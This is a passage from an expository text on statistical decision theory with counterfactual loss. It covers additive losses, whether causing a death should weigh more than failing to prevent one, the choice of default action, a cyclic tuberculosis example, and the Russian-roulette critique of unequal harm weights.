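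Another approach is to use only values that a trial can assess. In any mixture of types that fits a trial, moving 1 percent of patients from "survives either way" to "saved" and another 1 percent from "dies either way" to "killed" leaves both survival rates unchanged. The harm-weighted rule adds 1 for the extra patients saved and subtracts w for the extra patients killed, so the trial alone can determine its score only if w is 1.

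Koch and Imai (2025) prove a general version of this in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. When researchers know enough about patients to rule out confounding, they can compare policies without knowing the true mixture of types only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome under one option, plus a part that is the same whichever option we choose. They also prove that with only two options, any additive loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss based on actual outcomes. So for a choice between drug and no drug, we can't give extra weight to deaths the drug causes and still rely on the trial alone.

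With three or more options, an additive loss can change which option is best. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release an arrested person, supervise them or detain them until trial, and who may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crime adds 10 to the loss, detention adds 1 and prevents all crime, and detaining such a person adds another 2. If 20 percent of people commit a crime under supervision, the average loss from supervision is 2. The average loss from detention is 1.6 if 30 percent of people would commit no crime when released, and 2.4 if 70 percent would commit none. The judge should prefer detention in the first case and supervision in the second, although supervision and detention have the same results in both. An experiment could supply all these percentages, because it can measure the crime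 rate under each option separately.

### Is causing a death worse than failing to prevent one?

Suppose everyone agrees that the drug saves 49 percent of men and kills 21 percent, and that doctors cannot tell which men are which. The remaining disagreement, about how much weight to give the men the drug kills, is moral, and more data would not resolve it.

Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang defended an unequal weighting in 2022 by appealing to the Hippocratic principle "do no harm". On their reading, giving a patient a fatal drug is worse than withholding a drug that would have saved them. Sarvet and Stensrud question this reading because modern medical ethics requires due care, and two treatments with the same survival rate can both meet that standard, even if one of them saves some patients and kills as many others. A doctor who prescribes that one has not obviously broken the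 principle. They also object that the policy lets more patients die for the sake of a distinction that no patient can check, since nobody who dies on the drug can find out whether they would have lived without it.

The weighting also requires us to choose a default action. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm by comparing an action's outcome with that of the default. If the default is no treatment, a standard treatment harms a patient who dies of an allergic reaction to it. If the default is doing nothing, a bystander who doesn't help someone has failed to benefit them but has not harmed them.

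The choice of default can reverse a decision. If no drug is the default, a weight of 3 leads us to withhold the drug from men, as we saw. But if men already take the drug as standard, withdrawing it would save 21 percent of them and kill 49 percent. Under the same rule, we would keep giving the drug, because 21 is less than 3 × 49. The two decisions differ only because of what doctors were doing before.

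With more than two treatments, comparing them in pairs can also lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show this with an invented example of latent tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 6 die (1); 5 in 6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); half are cured with side effects (5) |
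| Weak antibiotics | 5 in 6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1 in 6 are cured without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better outcome than no treatment, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better outcome than strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment, which gives at least two thirds of patients a better outcome than weak antibiotics. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, so an expected-utility rule that uses these ranks as utilities rates them equally. Counting the people helped and harmed produces the cycle because it ignores how much better or worse each outcome is.

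Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that unequal weights are not irrational in themselves. They prove that preferences based on such utilities satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, if we define the preferences over all of a person's potential outcomes instead of only the one that occurs. Preferences can be circular when we judge each treatment only against the one alternative on offer.

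We can avoid the circle in the tuberculosis example by comparing every treatment with the same default, but the ranking then depends on which default we choose, and many people would find that choice arbitrary. If the default is no treatment, strong antibiotics rank first and weak antibiotics last. If the default is strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics rank first and no treatment last.

Koch and colleagues were also answering Gelman and Mikhaeil, who in *Russian roulette* (2024) used the two guns from their example to show that unequal weights can lead to an absurd recommendation. Suppose that surviving because you chose the seven-chamber gun counts half as much as surviving because you chose the six-chamber gun. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, the probability that you survive only because you chose the seven-chamber gun is 6/42, and the corresponding probability for the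 six-chamber gun is 5/42. Halving the first gives 3/42, so the rule favors the six-chamber gun, which is more likely to kill you.

Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge choosing between cash bail and release. Bail would prevent a new arrest for 14 percent of people and cause one for 12 percent. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm through coercion could reasonably prefer release, even though slightly more people would be arrested again. Koch and colleagues conclude that whether a weighting is sensible depends on the decision, since someone facing two guns, unlike the judge, has no reason to care which one saves them.

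Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest keeping the unequal weights but applying them to each option's probability of survival instead of to fixed outcomes. This favours the seven-chamber gun, which has the higher chance of survival. Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to extend a utility from outcomes to probabilities. Giving the full weight to whichever option has the higher probability favours the seven-chamber gun, but multiplying the probabilities together favours the six-chamber gun again.

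The weight also matters differently to a patient and to a policy-maker. As with the drug that also eased pain, one patient may take a risk that another would refuse. Sarvet and Stensrud accept that patients may decide on such grounds, but they object to a regulator using response types to set a policy for everyone, including people who don't believe that response types exist.
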